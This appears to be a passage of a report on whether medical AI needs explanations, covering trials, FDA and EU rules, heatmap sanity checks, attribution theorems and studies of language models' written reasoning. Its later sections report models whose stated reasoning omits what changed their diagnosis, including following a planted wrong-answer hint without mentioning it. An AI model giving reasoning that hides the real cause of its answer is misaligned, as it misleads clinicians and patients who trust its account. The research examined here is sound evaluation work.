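Psychologists have good evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain a choice often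 infer a likely cause, as an observer would, instead of finding it by introspection, so their explanations can be plausible without being faithful to how they chose.

Some self-reports are still useful. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Ericsson and Simon argued that people report more accurately when they describe what they are attending to as they work. A doctor who goes through the 67-year-old's possible diseases one by one can probably describe the steps fairly accurately, but a radiologist who sees at a glance that a film is abnormal may not be able to do the same.

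Two experiments suggest that part of an expert's judgment comes before any reason the expert could state. Kundel and Nodine (1975), in *Interpreting Chest Radiographs without Visual Search*, showed ten radiologists chest films for a fifth of a second, too short a time to look around. The radiologists still recognised 70% of the abnormal films, compared with 97% when they could look for as long as they liked. Evans and colleagues found in 2016 that radiologists who saw a mammogram for half a second could pick out women with breast cancer better than chance, though far from reliably. They could do this even when the mammogram showed only the other breast, which had no tumour to point to. Neither experiment tested the explanations that radiologists give in ordinary work, where they search the film and describe what they find.

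Doctors already use unexplained judgment in rules that researchers have tested. *Framework for Classifying Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Algorithms in Clinical Medicine* (Krive, 2023) notes that decisions about scanning for a clot in the lung depend heavily on whether the clinician thinks a clot is the likeliest diagnosis. In the YEARS rule, that opinion is one of three items, along with signs of a clot in the leg and coughing up blood. The doctor doesn't have to give reasons for it. If any item is present, a lower result on a blood test is enough to send the patient for a scan. When Van der Hulle and colleagues tested the rule in 2017, 18 (0.6%) of the 2,946 untreated patients whom it had cleared turned out to have a clot within three months.

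The YEARS result is close to an ideal example for those who favor testing. London adds that software is easier to test than a doctor, because developers can run it on thousands of known cases and correct it.

The comparison is limited, though, because a colleague can question the doctor. Asking what would change the doctor's mind, or whether they have noticed the swollen calf, may improve the decision even if the doctor's account of the original judgment is partly invented. This is a benefit of justification, in this report's sense, and the stockings experiment is not evidence against it. A language model can also answer such questions, unlike an image classifier such as CheXNet, but a good argument from it may be equally unconnected to its ranking.

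### Averages, new hospitals and old data

A trial measures what happens on average. Suppose doctors working alone miss 100 of 1,000 cases of pneumonia, and doctors using a new system miss 60. On average, the system is a clear success. But suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients had their X-rays taken on an unusual scanner, and 30 of the 60 missed cases were among them. For those 50 patients, the chance of a missed diagnosis has risen from about 10% to 60%. Researchers can find this only if someone thinks to analyse the results by scanner.

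Defenders of testing compare AI to lithium. Critics quoted by Blackman and Veerapen think the comparison fails because a doctor who prescribes lithium knows which facts about the patient went into the decision, and can decide not to prescribe it if the patient is very unlike the people in the trials. Critics also say that the results of drug trials carry over to new settings better than those of AI trials. They cite a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the photographs taken in a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting.

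Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare the patient with the people in the training data, if the developer publishes who they were. An explanation of one output wouldn't show whether the system works in another hospital, and a sensible-looking explanation can accompany a wrong answer. Comparing patients is a fair reply for age or ethnicity, but it works less well for a shortcut, which may rely on something that no table of patient characteristics records, such as a metal marker.

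An algorithm can also become less reliable over time. Véliz and colleagues imagine one that has learned to expect severe cancer in patients from a postcode with a toxic factory. When the factory closes five years later, the extra risk disappears, but the algorithm may overdiagnose severe disease there. Any unnecessary operations that result would be hard to spot, because removing a tumour that would never have caused trouble looks like a cure. Véliz and colleagues also note that aspirin keeps working in the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data.

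But Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal such overtreatment, so their example supports repeated and better testing at least as much as it supports explanation. An explanation that included the postcode would still help, because it would give someone a reason to run the trial.

### Contesting a diagnosis and answering for it

Suppose a validated system recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Holm, who takes the case from Bjerring and Busch, argues that the system's accuracy isn't enough for a decision that doctor and patient are supposed to make together. The patient will want to know why this operation is likely to work better than a smaller one. Véliz and colleagues worry that the recommendation may also contain a hidden judgment about how much pain is worth enduring for extra years of life.

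Durán and Jongsma reply that much of this trouble comes from offering a single recommendation. A system that ranked several treatments, with their risks and side effects, would let the patient apply her own values even if nobody could follow the ranking. But this would not address errors of fact. If the 67-year-old's record wrongly mentions a ten-hour flight, and the system ranks a clot first because of it, the patient is the person most likely to spot the mistake, but has nothing to correct if told only that the system did well on 20,000 other people.

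What patients want is less clear. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 interview and focus-group studies and found that patients were under-represented in them. In one, Australian women broadly accepted AI in breast screening if it performed well and people stayed involved. In another, patients at a Dutch radiology department cared about proof that the technology worked, but also about how the procedure worked and who was accountable.

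Durán and Jongsma observe that doctors use MRI scanners without fully understanding them and are still accountable for the results. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a scanner gives the doctor an image to interpret, while a diagnostic system supplies the interpretation. Holm argues that clinicians remain responsible for combining that interpretation with everything else they know about the patient, and need to understand it to do so.

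The Bayes calculation shows why this can go wrong. Suppose a system has already counted the crackles when it reports a 56% probability of pneumonia. A doctor who doesn't know that and counts them again multiplies the odds of 1.25 by 5 and gets about 86%. A list of the system's inputs would prevent this mistake, even without an explanation of how the system weighed them.

### What the law requires

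In the United States, a law from 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exemption in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued in January to replace a version from 2022. The software has to meet four conditions, which officials explained in a March presentation, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026):

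- It doesn't process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
- It works with medical information of the kind clinicians use, such as symptoms, certain test results and guidelines.
- It gives a health professional recommendations, without replacing their judgment.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

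The FDA's recommendations for meeting the fourth condition are mostly about testing, though the condition itself sounds like a demand for explanation. The agency recommends that developers state the intended use and the required inputs, and describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation. For each case, the software should show relevant facts about the patient and what is known and unknown. A developer could apparently do all this without showing how the model weighed the fever.

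Software that fails the test remains a device under FDA oversight, but the law doesn't forbid it. CheXNet would fail the first condition however well it explained itself, because it analyses an image. A program that gave the 67-year-old's doctor a differential diagnosis based on symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values could avoid that oversight. Even if the program named only one disease, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules, as long as the alternatives are highly improbable and the program meets the other conditions. A sepsis alarm would remain under oversight because the FDA counts urgency against the fourth condition, since people in an emergency have too little time to review the software's output and tend to over-rely on it.

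Device regulation doesn't guarantee the trials that London wants, either. Babic and colleagues reported in 2021 that the FDA had cleared most AI devices, usually without a clinical trial, by finding them substantially equivalent to products already on the market.

The European Union's 2024 AI Act classes diagnostic software as high-risk if it is a medical device that an outside body must assess. Article 13 requires such software to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, with instructions that state its accuracy and known limits. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee and override it. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. But that right covers a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes triage of emergency patients and leaves out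 most diagnostic devices.

The original timetable applied the high-risk requirements to the listed uses from 2 August 2026 and to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest, so developers need to check whether an amendment in force has changed them.

Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, covers decisions that software makes alone. *Levels of explicability for medical artificial intelligence* (Ursin, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) found no binding right to an explanation in it, only a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice read that phrase more broadly, ruling in a case about an automated credit check that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their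 data. This rule would mostly not apply when a doctor weighs the software's output and makes the decision.

Ursin and colleagues propose that doctors seeking consent to treatment should always disclose that they are using AI, and should offer more explanation the more invasive and less reversible the treatment is. By that standard, the 67-year-old could probably start antibiotics with very little explanation, but the woman facing a double mastectomy would be entitled to a great deal.

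### What would show that testing is enough

The most direct evidence on whether explanations are needed would come from a trial that randomly assigned patients to usual care, to doctors using a system without explanations, or to doctors using the same system with them. If patients did better with the system than with usual care, and the explanations neither improved their health further nor helped doctors catch the system's errors, there would be little clinical reason to require them. High accuracy on stored cases wouldn't be enough, and the trial would have to measure patients' health, because a more accurate diagnosis doesn't always lead to better treatment.

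Even careful trials can fall short of this. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested a system that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs without a doctor reading them. Among 900 people at ten primary care sites, it detected 87% of those with the disease and cleared 91% of those without it. London recommends this kind of test and cites this one. But the researchers compared the system with specialists' readings of eye images, and didn't follow patients to see whether more of them kept their sight.

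A hospital would also need results from places with different scanners and patients, and a new check whenever the model or the population changed. Small groups of patients are the hardest to test. If a system makes no serious mistakes in *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% in some group therefore takes about 300 of its members with no serious mistakes. If the group makes up one patient in 200, the trial has to enrol about 60,000 people, and someone must already have thought to check that group. An audit that finds the model using a shortcut can identify such a group with far fewer patients.

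## Do heatmaps and feature scores show what the model used?

An audit can find a shortcut only if the explanation tool points to what the model used. Even a faithful heatmap doesn't show what the model detected at the bright spot. On a film 35 cm wide, each cell of a 7 × 7 Grad-CAM map spans about 5 cm of chest. The cell over the 67-year-old's shadow also contains parts of two or three ribs and perhaps a wire from a heart monitor. To find out whether the wire raised the score, someone has to remove it from the image and run the model again.

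A doctor who knows about this gap can allow for it, but it is harder to allow for a heatmap that barely depends on the model.

### Scrambling the model

A heatmap that reflects what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from last to first, and compared the maps before and after each step. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network could only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

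The images were everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by Grad-CAM's, failed in the same way. Both methods' maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without any training. On a chest X-ray, such a map would presumably trace the ribs and the border of the heart, and might well impress a doctor.

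Integrated gradients is a method that adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After Adebayo and colleagues randomized several blocks of the model's layers, a viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map, although the positive and negative values no longer matched the original ones. They concluded that people can't judge these maps by eye.

Passing shows only that a map depends on the model's weights, and the map can still misrepresent what they do. Built-in explanations can also fail. The patch selection in Parveen and Zia's lung-nodule model failed the shuffled-label test, and three post-hoc methods were better at ranking the patches by importance.

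### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) ran the weight test and other tests on chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They applied eight heatmap methods to networks trained to detect pneumonia or a collapsed lung, and scored how well each map picked out the region experts had marked. A score of 1 would mean the brightest pixels covered exactly that region.

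| | Collapsed lung | Pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst heatmap method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| Average of the marked regions in earlier films | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Best heatmap method (XRAI) | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The second row comes from a fixed picture of where the disease usually appears, used for every patient. Only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of pixels, did significantly better than that picture. But XRAI failed the weight test for both diseases, so although it was best at finding disease, it was a poor guide to what the network had learned. Grad-CAM passed the weight test for both diseases but did no better than the fixed picture.

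Guided backpropagation also passed, although it had failed in the earlier study. Arun and colleagues passed a method if scrambling the weights changed its map at least as much as switching to another patient's image would. Whether a method passes therefore depends partly on the threshold researchers choose, and probably on the network and images as well.

The team also trained the same network twice from different starting values and compared the two sets of maps. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, XRAI scored 0.84 for pneumonia and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of the film, scored 0.27. All eight methods failed at least one of the study's criteria. Similarity between the two networks' maps is a debatable criterion, because networks can reach similar accuracy by using different cues, and faithful maps would then differ. Arun and colleagues acknowledge that the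 maps need not match.

Scoring maps against experts' outlines has a similar weakness. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube, and a network may learn to recognise the tube. A faithful map would then highlight the tube and score poorly, because much of the tube lies outside the outline. The score measures whether a map is plausible rather than faithful. Researchers can also train a network so that its maps fall on the right region, but *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) warns in its title against treating this as an improvement in faithfulness.

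Still, a doctor will take a bright patch as the location of the disease, so it matters how often that location is right. Saporta, Gui and colleagues compared heatmaps with radiologists at locating disease in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (2022). According to Ridley, in *Solving the 'black box'*, they tested seven heatmap methods on ten conditions, and all seven did consistently worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, and did better when the model was confident.

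Heatmaps still locate findings less accurately than radiologists do. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) checked whether the brightest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline of a finding. Across 520 findings on films from Stanford, the brightest point fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time with a convolutional network and 38.1% with a vision transformer. When radiologists marked the most representative point, they hit the outline 88.8% of the time. Results varied widely by finding. The convolutional network's maps hit an enlarged heart 96% of the time on NIH films, but hit thickening of the lung's lining only 5% of the time on films from Hanoi. Larger networks do not reliably solve the problem, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation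 Quality* (2026).

### Whether a map gives away a mistake

Hospitals often show heatmaps in the hope that a doctor will notice when the model uses the wrong part of the image. Chapagai and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They trained both networks on NIH films and ran them on films from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were false alarms, so there were many mistakes to catch.

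For each map, the researchers calculated how strongly it concentrated on the chest. If 70% of a map's brightness falls inside the chest and the chest fills 45% of the image, the result is 0.70 / 0.45 ≈ 1.6. An evenly spread map gets 1. They then asked how often a correct finding had a higher value than a false alarm, and did the same for the model's confidence, measured by how far its output was from the threshold. Guessing would give 0.5. These are the results for the convolutional network:

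| | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Map's concentration on the chest | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| Model's confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |

The heatmap did not help identify the model's errors at two of the three sites, and it was worse at this than the model's confidence at all three. Chapagai and colleagues also built an error detector from the model's confidence, calibrated it at the NIH, and tested whether adding the map improved it. Their results rule out a gain of more than 0.011 at any site. In Hanoi, adding the map made the detector for the convolutional network worse. More concentrated maps were associated with slightly more false alarms at the NIH but with fewer in Hanoi.

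These maps had passed the weight test, so they did depend on what the networks had learned. But a confident false alarm also comes from strong evidence inside the chest. If the network mistakes fluid from heart failure for pneumonia in the 67-year-old, the map will probably highlight the lung, as it would if the diagnosis were right.

The measure is crude because a map that highlights the wrong lung gets as good a value as one that highlights the correct lung. A radiologist might notice the difference, but none looked at the maps in this study, so it can't show how much a person would catch. With labelled cases from Stanford, the map helped a little in detecting findings that the networks had missed. But a hospital with such cases could also use them to reset the model's thresholds. That seems more urgent, since with the NIH thresholds the convolutional network detected fluid in the lung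 tissue in under 1% of the Stanford films that showed it.

Heatmaps for newer models may be even less reliable. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) examined medical vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. The study tested whether each heatmap overlapped the marked region more than it overlapped boxes placed elsewhere, and how closely it matched radiologists' outlines. It also covered the film one patch at a time to see whether the bright patches affected the answer. Every vision-language model failed at least one of the three checks. The classifiers trained on chest films, an older and narrower kind of system included for comparison, passed all three, which is the best recent result for heatmaps here.

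### When two tools disagree

If Grad-CAM highlights the 67-year-old's shadow and SHAP, a popular program for estimating Shapley values, highlights the edge of the film, at most one of them can be a good guide to what mattered most. Chapagai and colleagues found that how much the tools agreed depended on the network. For the convolutional network, Grad-CAM and SHAP gave similar rankings of which maps were most concentrated on the chest, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.79. For the vision transformer, Grad-CAM's rankings correlated only weakly (0.08 to 0.22) with those of SHAP or LIME, which hides regions of the image at random and fits a simple model to the changes in output.

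da Silva (2026), in *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, compared five versions of such tools on three networks that look for breast cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue. The ranking depended on the yardstick. Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM, overlapped most with pathologists' outlines, although its lead over SHAP was not statistically significant. SHAP came first on faithfulness. Blanking out the pixels it ranked highest, a few at a time, lowered the predicted probability of cancer by an average of 0.61, compared with 0.57 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.44 for Grad-CAM.

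The areas the tools highlighted partly overlapped, with overlap scores between pairs of tools ranging from 0.52 to 0.71. For two highlighted areas of equal size, that means they shared about 52% to 71% of their area. da Silva takes the higher scores as a sign that the tools found what the networks used, and suggests treating regions that at least two tools highlight as high-confidence.

That inference is risky because tools can agree when they all respond to the most conspicuous tissue, as an edge detector would. The comparison with pathologists covered only patches that the networks had classified correctly, so it doesn't show whether the tools overlap as well on patches the networks misclassified. Da Silva also reports that more accurate networks had maps closer to the pathologists' outlines, with a correlation of 0.81 across 15 combinations, but those combinations include only three networks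 and therefore only three accuracy values.

When two maps conflict, the worst thing a doctor can do is pick the one that fits the diagnosis they already had in mind. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* recommends checking the product's validation data, reporting the conflict to the vendor or the hospital's informatics team, and relying on neither map in the meantime.

### Why a feature score can't predict the effect of a change

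So far the evidence concerns particular tools and networks, and a better tool might do better. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a limit that holds for a whole class of methods. Its members have two properties that people usually count as advantages:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this patient and its average output for some reference group. The Shapley values for fever and shadow did this when they added up to 0.70.
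- Linearity: if the model simply adds up a separate curve for each feature, each feature gets the score it would have got on its own.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both. Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether such scores can reveal how the output would respond if one feature changed.

Suppose two models estimate the risk of pneumonia from temperature alone. The patient's temperature is 39.0 °C, and the reference person's is 37.0 °C.

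| Temperature (°C) | Risk in model A | Risk in model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 37.0 (reference) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 38.5 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 39.0 (patient) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 39.5 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Completeness requires the temperature score to be 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40 in both models. But if the patient's temperature rises by half a degree, the predicted risk goes up in model A and down in model B, and nobody can tell from the 0.40 which model they have. A score of zero can be just as misleading, because a model might predict a risk of 0.20 at both 37.0 and 39.0 even if its prediction changes steeply in between.

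The theorem generalises this to any rule that uses the score to decide whether the output would rise or fall. Such a rule has some chance of recognising a model whose output rises, and some chance of recognising one whose output falls. If the scoring method is complete and linear, these two chances, each measured in the worst case over all the models the rule might face, add up to at most 100%. Tossing a coin reaches that limit with 50% each, and always answering "rise" reaches it with 100% and 0%. The same limit applies to deciding whether the output depends on a feature at all, such as the pixels of a watermark.

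The proof requires the feature to vary over a range, or at least take more than a few values, and the reference group to include values outside the range in question. The model must also come from a family flexible enough to behave in any given way near the patient and then bend elsewhere to keep the total the same. Model B does this by rising steeply and then turning down. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough.

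There are several exceptions. If the model is a straight line, these methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change in the input, the plain gradient gives the right answer, but SHAP and integrated gradients can still fail because they also depend on how the model behaves at distant reference values. A developer who knows more about the model, such as that risk never falls as temperature rises, can rule out model B. In an additive model, a doctor can look at the feature's curve instead of its score.

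The theorem concerns the worst case, so real networks might behave better. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables, on subjects such as wine and credit applications, and three were sets of small images. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images. None of the data were clinical, and the image tests changed one pixel at a time, while doctors don't interpret scans pixel by pixel. Still, the results suggest that the theorem is relevant to more than contrived models.

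The theorem doesn't rule out using Shapley values to divide up a risk. But it would be a mistake to read "fever: +0.30" as a forecast of how much the risk would fall without the fever, because it would fall by 0.40.

### Asking the model directly

That figure of 0.40 came from running the model without the fever. Neither the theorem nor the disappointing heatmaps count against this approach, which tests how a model responds to a change by making the change and checking the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend it, and calculate how many runs a guarantee would require. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels and the question is whether changing them by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs of the model are enough to detect such an effect at least 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That is a lot for one film, though feasible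 for a developer, and the number rises very fast as more pixels are tested.

Answering a narrow question about one patient takes far fewer runs. If painting over the metal marker leaves the score for the 67-year-old's film at 0.80, but removing the shadow lowers it to 0.30, the doctor knows that this model's score for this film depends far more on the shadow than on the marker.

The score can depend on how the test hides part of the image. A white square over the lung may look like dense consolidation and a black one like air outside the lung, so the square itself may change the score. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, notes that filling the gap with a fixed value can distort such tests. Filling it with realistic tissue is better. A vision transformer can skip the hidden patches, which the study recommends but few medical researchers do yet. The faithfulness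 test by da Silva used a fixed value, the average colour of the image, so its rankings deserve some caution.

If the marker and the look the scanner gives the film both reveal the hospital, painting over the marker may not change the network's output, because the network can still use the other cue. The test would show that the network relies on these cues only if someone thought to remove both.

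Heatmaps and feature scores are still useful for deciding what to remove first, which is all an auditor needs from them. Without the follow-up removal experiment, Ghassemi and colleagues still seem right to argue against relying on them for a single patient.

### Checks before relying on an explanation for one patient

The studies suggest what a hospital should ask for before a doctor relies on a post-hoc explanation of the 67-year-old's result. The developer can prepare most of it in advance.

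1. The explanation should answer a stated question that someone can check by running the model again, such as whether the result would still be pneumonia without the shadow. "What was important?" is too vague to test.
2. It should change substantially when the developer scrambles the weights of this particular network, or trains a copy on shuffled labels. A pass on photographs, or on another network, isn't enough.
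3. On the patient's own film, removing the highlighted region should change the output more than removing other regions of the same size. The result should hold for more than one way of filling the gap.
4. Shifting the film by a few pixels should leave both the output and the explanation nearly unchanged. If a second tool gives a very different answer, the doctor should use neither until someone has found out why.
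5. It should reveal a shortcut that the developer has planted on purpose, for example in a copy of the network trained on films where only the pneumonia cases carry a certain marker.
6. On cases from the hospital where doctors will use it, with known diagnoses, it should help to separate the model's correct results from its mistakes better than the model's confidence does alone. For positive findings, the maps that Chapagai and colleagues tested did not meet this standard at any of their three sites, even after local recalibration.

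## Does written reasoning show what produced the diagnosis?

The most dependable way to check a heatmap is to change the film and rerun the model. Researchers check a language model's written reasoning similarly, by changing something and seeing whether the text and the diagnosis respond as they should. Most of these tests don't require access to the model's weights, so outsiders can run them on commercial systems.

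Suppose a model has read the 67-year-old's chart and ranked pneumonia first and a clot second. Its reasoning cites the fever, the crackles and the shadow, and adds that a ten-hour flight keeps the clot on the list. A researcher could test this reasoning in several ways:

- Remove or corrupt a step, such as the sentence about the crackles, and have the model answer from what is left. Some researchers delete the cited finding from the chart instead.
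- Change a clinical fact in the chart, for instance from "ankles not swollen" to "both ankles swollen", and see whether the reasoning and the ranking respond.
- Plant a hint, such as a line saying that the referring doctor suspects a clot, and see whether the ranking moves and whether the reasoning mentions the line.

A model can answer differently each time, so the researcher runs the chart 20 times with the referring doctor's hint and 20 times without it. Suppose the model ranks a clot first in 14 runs with the hint and in 1 run without it. The hint probably caused nearly all of that difference. If all 14 explanations cite the flight and none mentions the referring doctor, a reader will conclude that the flight decided the diagnosis, even though the model almost always preferred pneumonia when the chart included the flight but not the hint. Every statement in the explanations may be true,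 but they omit the hint that probably changed the diagnosis.

### Removing the findings a model cites

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions from MedQA, in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps, each backed by an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of these removals changed the answer.

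They also report that removals helped more often than they hurt, and think this probably means the stated steps weren't the real reasons. For ChatGPT-5, removing a quotation spoiled 5% of the right answers and corrected 31% of the wrong ones. But the model had answered 92 questions correctly and only 8 incorrectly, so the second percentage is based on very few questions. Its accuracy over all the removals fell slightly, from 92% to 90%. A model that is unsure enough to get a question wrong may also choose differently on a second attempt, whatever the researchers remove.

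In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test with six models and 150 MedQA questions. When they removed a clinical concept that a model had cited, its answer changed 23.3% of the time. The rate was lower when the original answer was right (21.2%) than when it was wrong (39.8%), and lower for models that gave the same answer across runs. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and rationalise them afterwards. If so, a doctor can't treat accuracy or consistency as a sign that the stated reasons produced the answer.

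The Bayes calculation illustrates a less worrying interpretation. Suppose it starts from odds of 0.25 for pneumonia and uses three independent findings, with likelihood ratios of 5 for the crackles, 4 for the fever and 6 for the shadow. The final odds are 0.25 × 5 × 4 × 6 = 30, or a probability of about 97%. The probability is 86% without the crackles, 88% without the fever and 83% without the shadow. Pneumonia remains the most likely diagnosis in all three cases, so the test would classify all three reasons as unused, although the calculation used every one of them.

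A test that counts only changed answers can wrongly mark a faithful explanation as unfaithful when the evidence is strong, which is also when answers tend to be right. Measuring the change in the answer's probability would avoid this problem. Some concepts in the Bolla study also weren't findings. In its published example, the model cited DiGeorge syndrome, a conclusion that doesn't appear in the study's summary of the case, so it's unclear what the researchers removed from the question to test it.

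A changed answer doesn't by itself show that the explanation was faithful either, according to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review that describes faithfulness as the clearest gap in how people grade these models. The answer may change only because blacking out a phrase leaves a sentence that the model can't make sense of.

### Changing a clinical fact

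*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these medical studies. It tested 14 models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using 17 kinds of edit to the written reasoning and 13 to the question. One question asked which drug prevents acute mountain sickness. When the researchers changed "acute" to "chronic", Llama-3.1-8B still wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer.

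They made 10,615 such edits, which changed the patient's age or sex, negated a statement about the patient, or reversed the severity of a condition. For each edit, they checked whether the reasoning mentioned the new fact and whether the answer changed. The figures are percentages of all the edits.

| | Answer unchanged | Answer changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning registered the edit | 7.6 | 2.9 |
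| Reasoning did not register it | 72.9 | 16.6 |

These results cover the 11 models with downloadable weights. The researchers hadn't stored the reasoning of the other three, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They first searched the reasoning for particular words, which gave a result of 72.9%. A language model that judged the reasoning by its meaning gave almost the same result, 74.3%.

An unchanged answer was usually fine, so the 72.9% is less damning than it sounds. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and in 98.5% of them neither thought the edit had clearly made a different answer correct. Changing the answer could be more dangerous. The clinicians rated 75 changed answers for harm, and both considered 10 of them harmful. In one case, a change to the patient's age or sex led a model to treat what looked like sepsis as non-urgent.

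The main evidence against the models is that their reasoning didn't mention the new fact. If the 67-year-old's age made no difference to the diagnosis, an explanation that left it out would only be brief. But an explanation that describes an acute illness when the question says "chronic" is wrong about the patient. The 72.9% figure includes both kinds of explanation. Xu and colleagues call the reasoning "decorative", meaning that it doesn't determine the answer, which they say is a weaker criticism than calling it unfaithful.

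The 16.6% gets less attention but seems more troubling. The models always chose the most likely next word, which removes most of the randomness, so the new fact probably changed these answers. A doctor reading the reasoning couldn't have known that it did.

Two further tests support the "decorative" verdict. For most models, damaging the reasoning hardly affected accuracy. Nine models also answered about as accurately when they wrote no reasoning, with a median difference of 0.4 percentage points. But some of the damage was trivial. One edit changed a random number by at most 7, and that number could be a step's label. Another added a remark, for example that this kind of problem is common in undergraduate courses. The researchers also cut the reasoning short, but the model could rewrite the missing steps before it answered.

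The models with downloadable weights were also small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and newer ones have replaced them. Two of them wrote only about 21 words of reasoning per question, which left little room for anything to show up. A model may also know the answer to a published exam question without working it out. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 77% to 39%, so it seems to have relied heavily on the position of the options. If a model can answer without reasoning, the test can't show whether it would use its reasoning on a case that required it.

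### Editing what a model wrote about an image

Models that take images have given a more favourable result. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tested LLaVA-Med and MedGemma on questions about X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Each model first wrote its reasoning. Another language model then changed one detail in it, such as "left" to "right" or "mild" to "severe", and worked out what answer the altered text implied.

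The researchers gave the altered text back to the models in two ways. When they presented it as evidence and told the model to trust it, LLaVA-Med gave the answer it implied 33.3% of the time and MedGemma 55.9%. When they put it in place of the model's own reasoning, so that the model only had to add an answer, the rates rose to 73.5% and 61.6%. For LLaVA-Med, how much the reasoning seemed to matter therefore depended heavily on how the researchers inserted the text.

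This may also explain much of the difference from the Xu study. Bhowal and colleagues changed details that should alter the answer, then made the models answer before they could reason their way back to the original one. They showed that written reasoning can determine an answer, even in fairly small models.

This dependence on the written reasoning has a drawback for a radiologist, because the models followed changes in the text while the image stayed the same. If the altered reasoning put the 67-year-old's shadow in the left lung, and the model agreed although the film showed it on the right, the reasoning would have produced the answer, but by overriding the film. Both models depended on the text even more when the researchers replaced the image with a plain grey one. They followed swaps of left and right least often.

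In work on chest X-rays summarised by Bhowal and colleagues, Moll and colleagues found that planted text altered the explanations more than changes to the image did. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that existing methods for identifying which part of the film drove a model's prediction often miss it, so they can't easily show what the written explanations leave out.

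### Planting a wrong answer

In another experiment, Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each of their 100 questions that named a wrong option as the correct answer. They then searched each explanation for phrases such as "the hint suggests".

| | Chose the hinted wrong answer | Mentioned using the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT-5 | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 85% | 0% |

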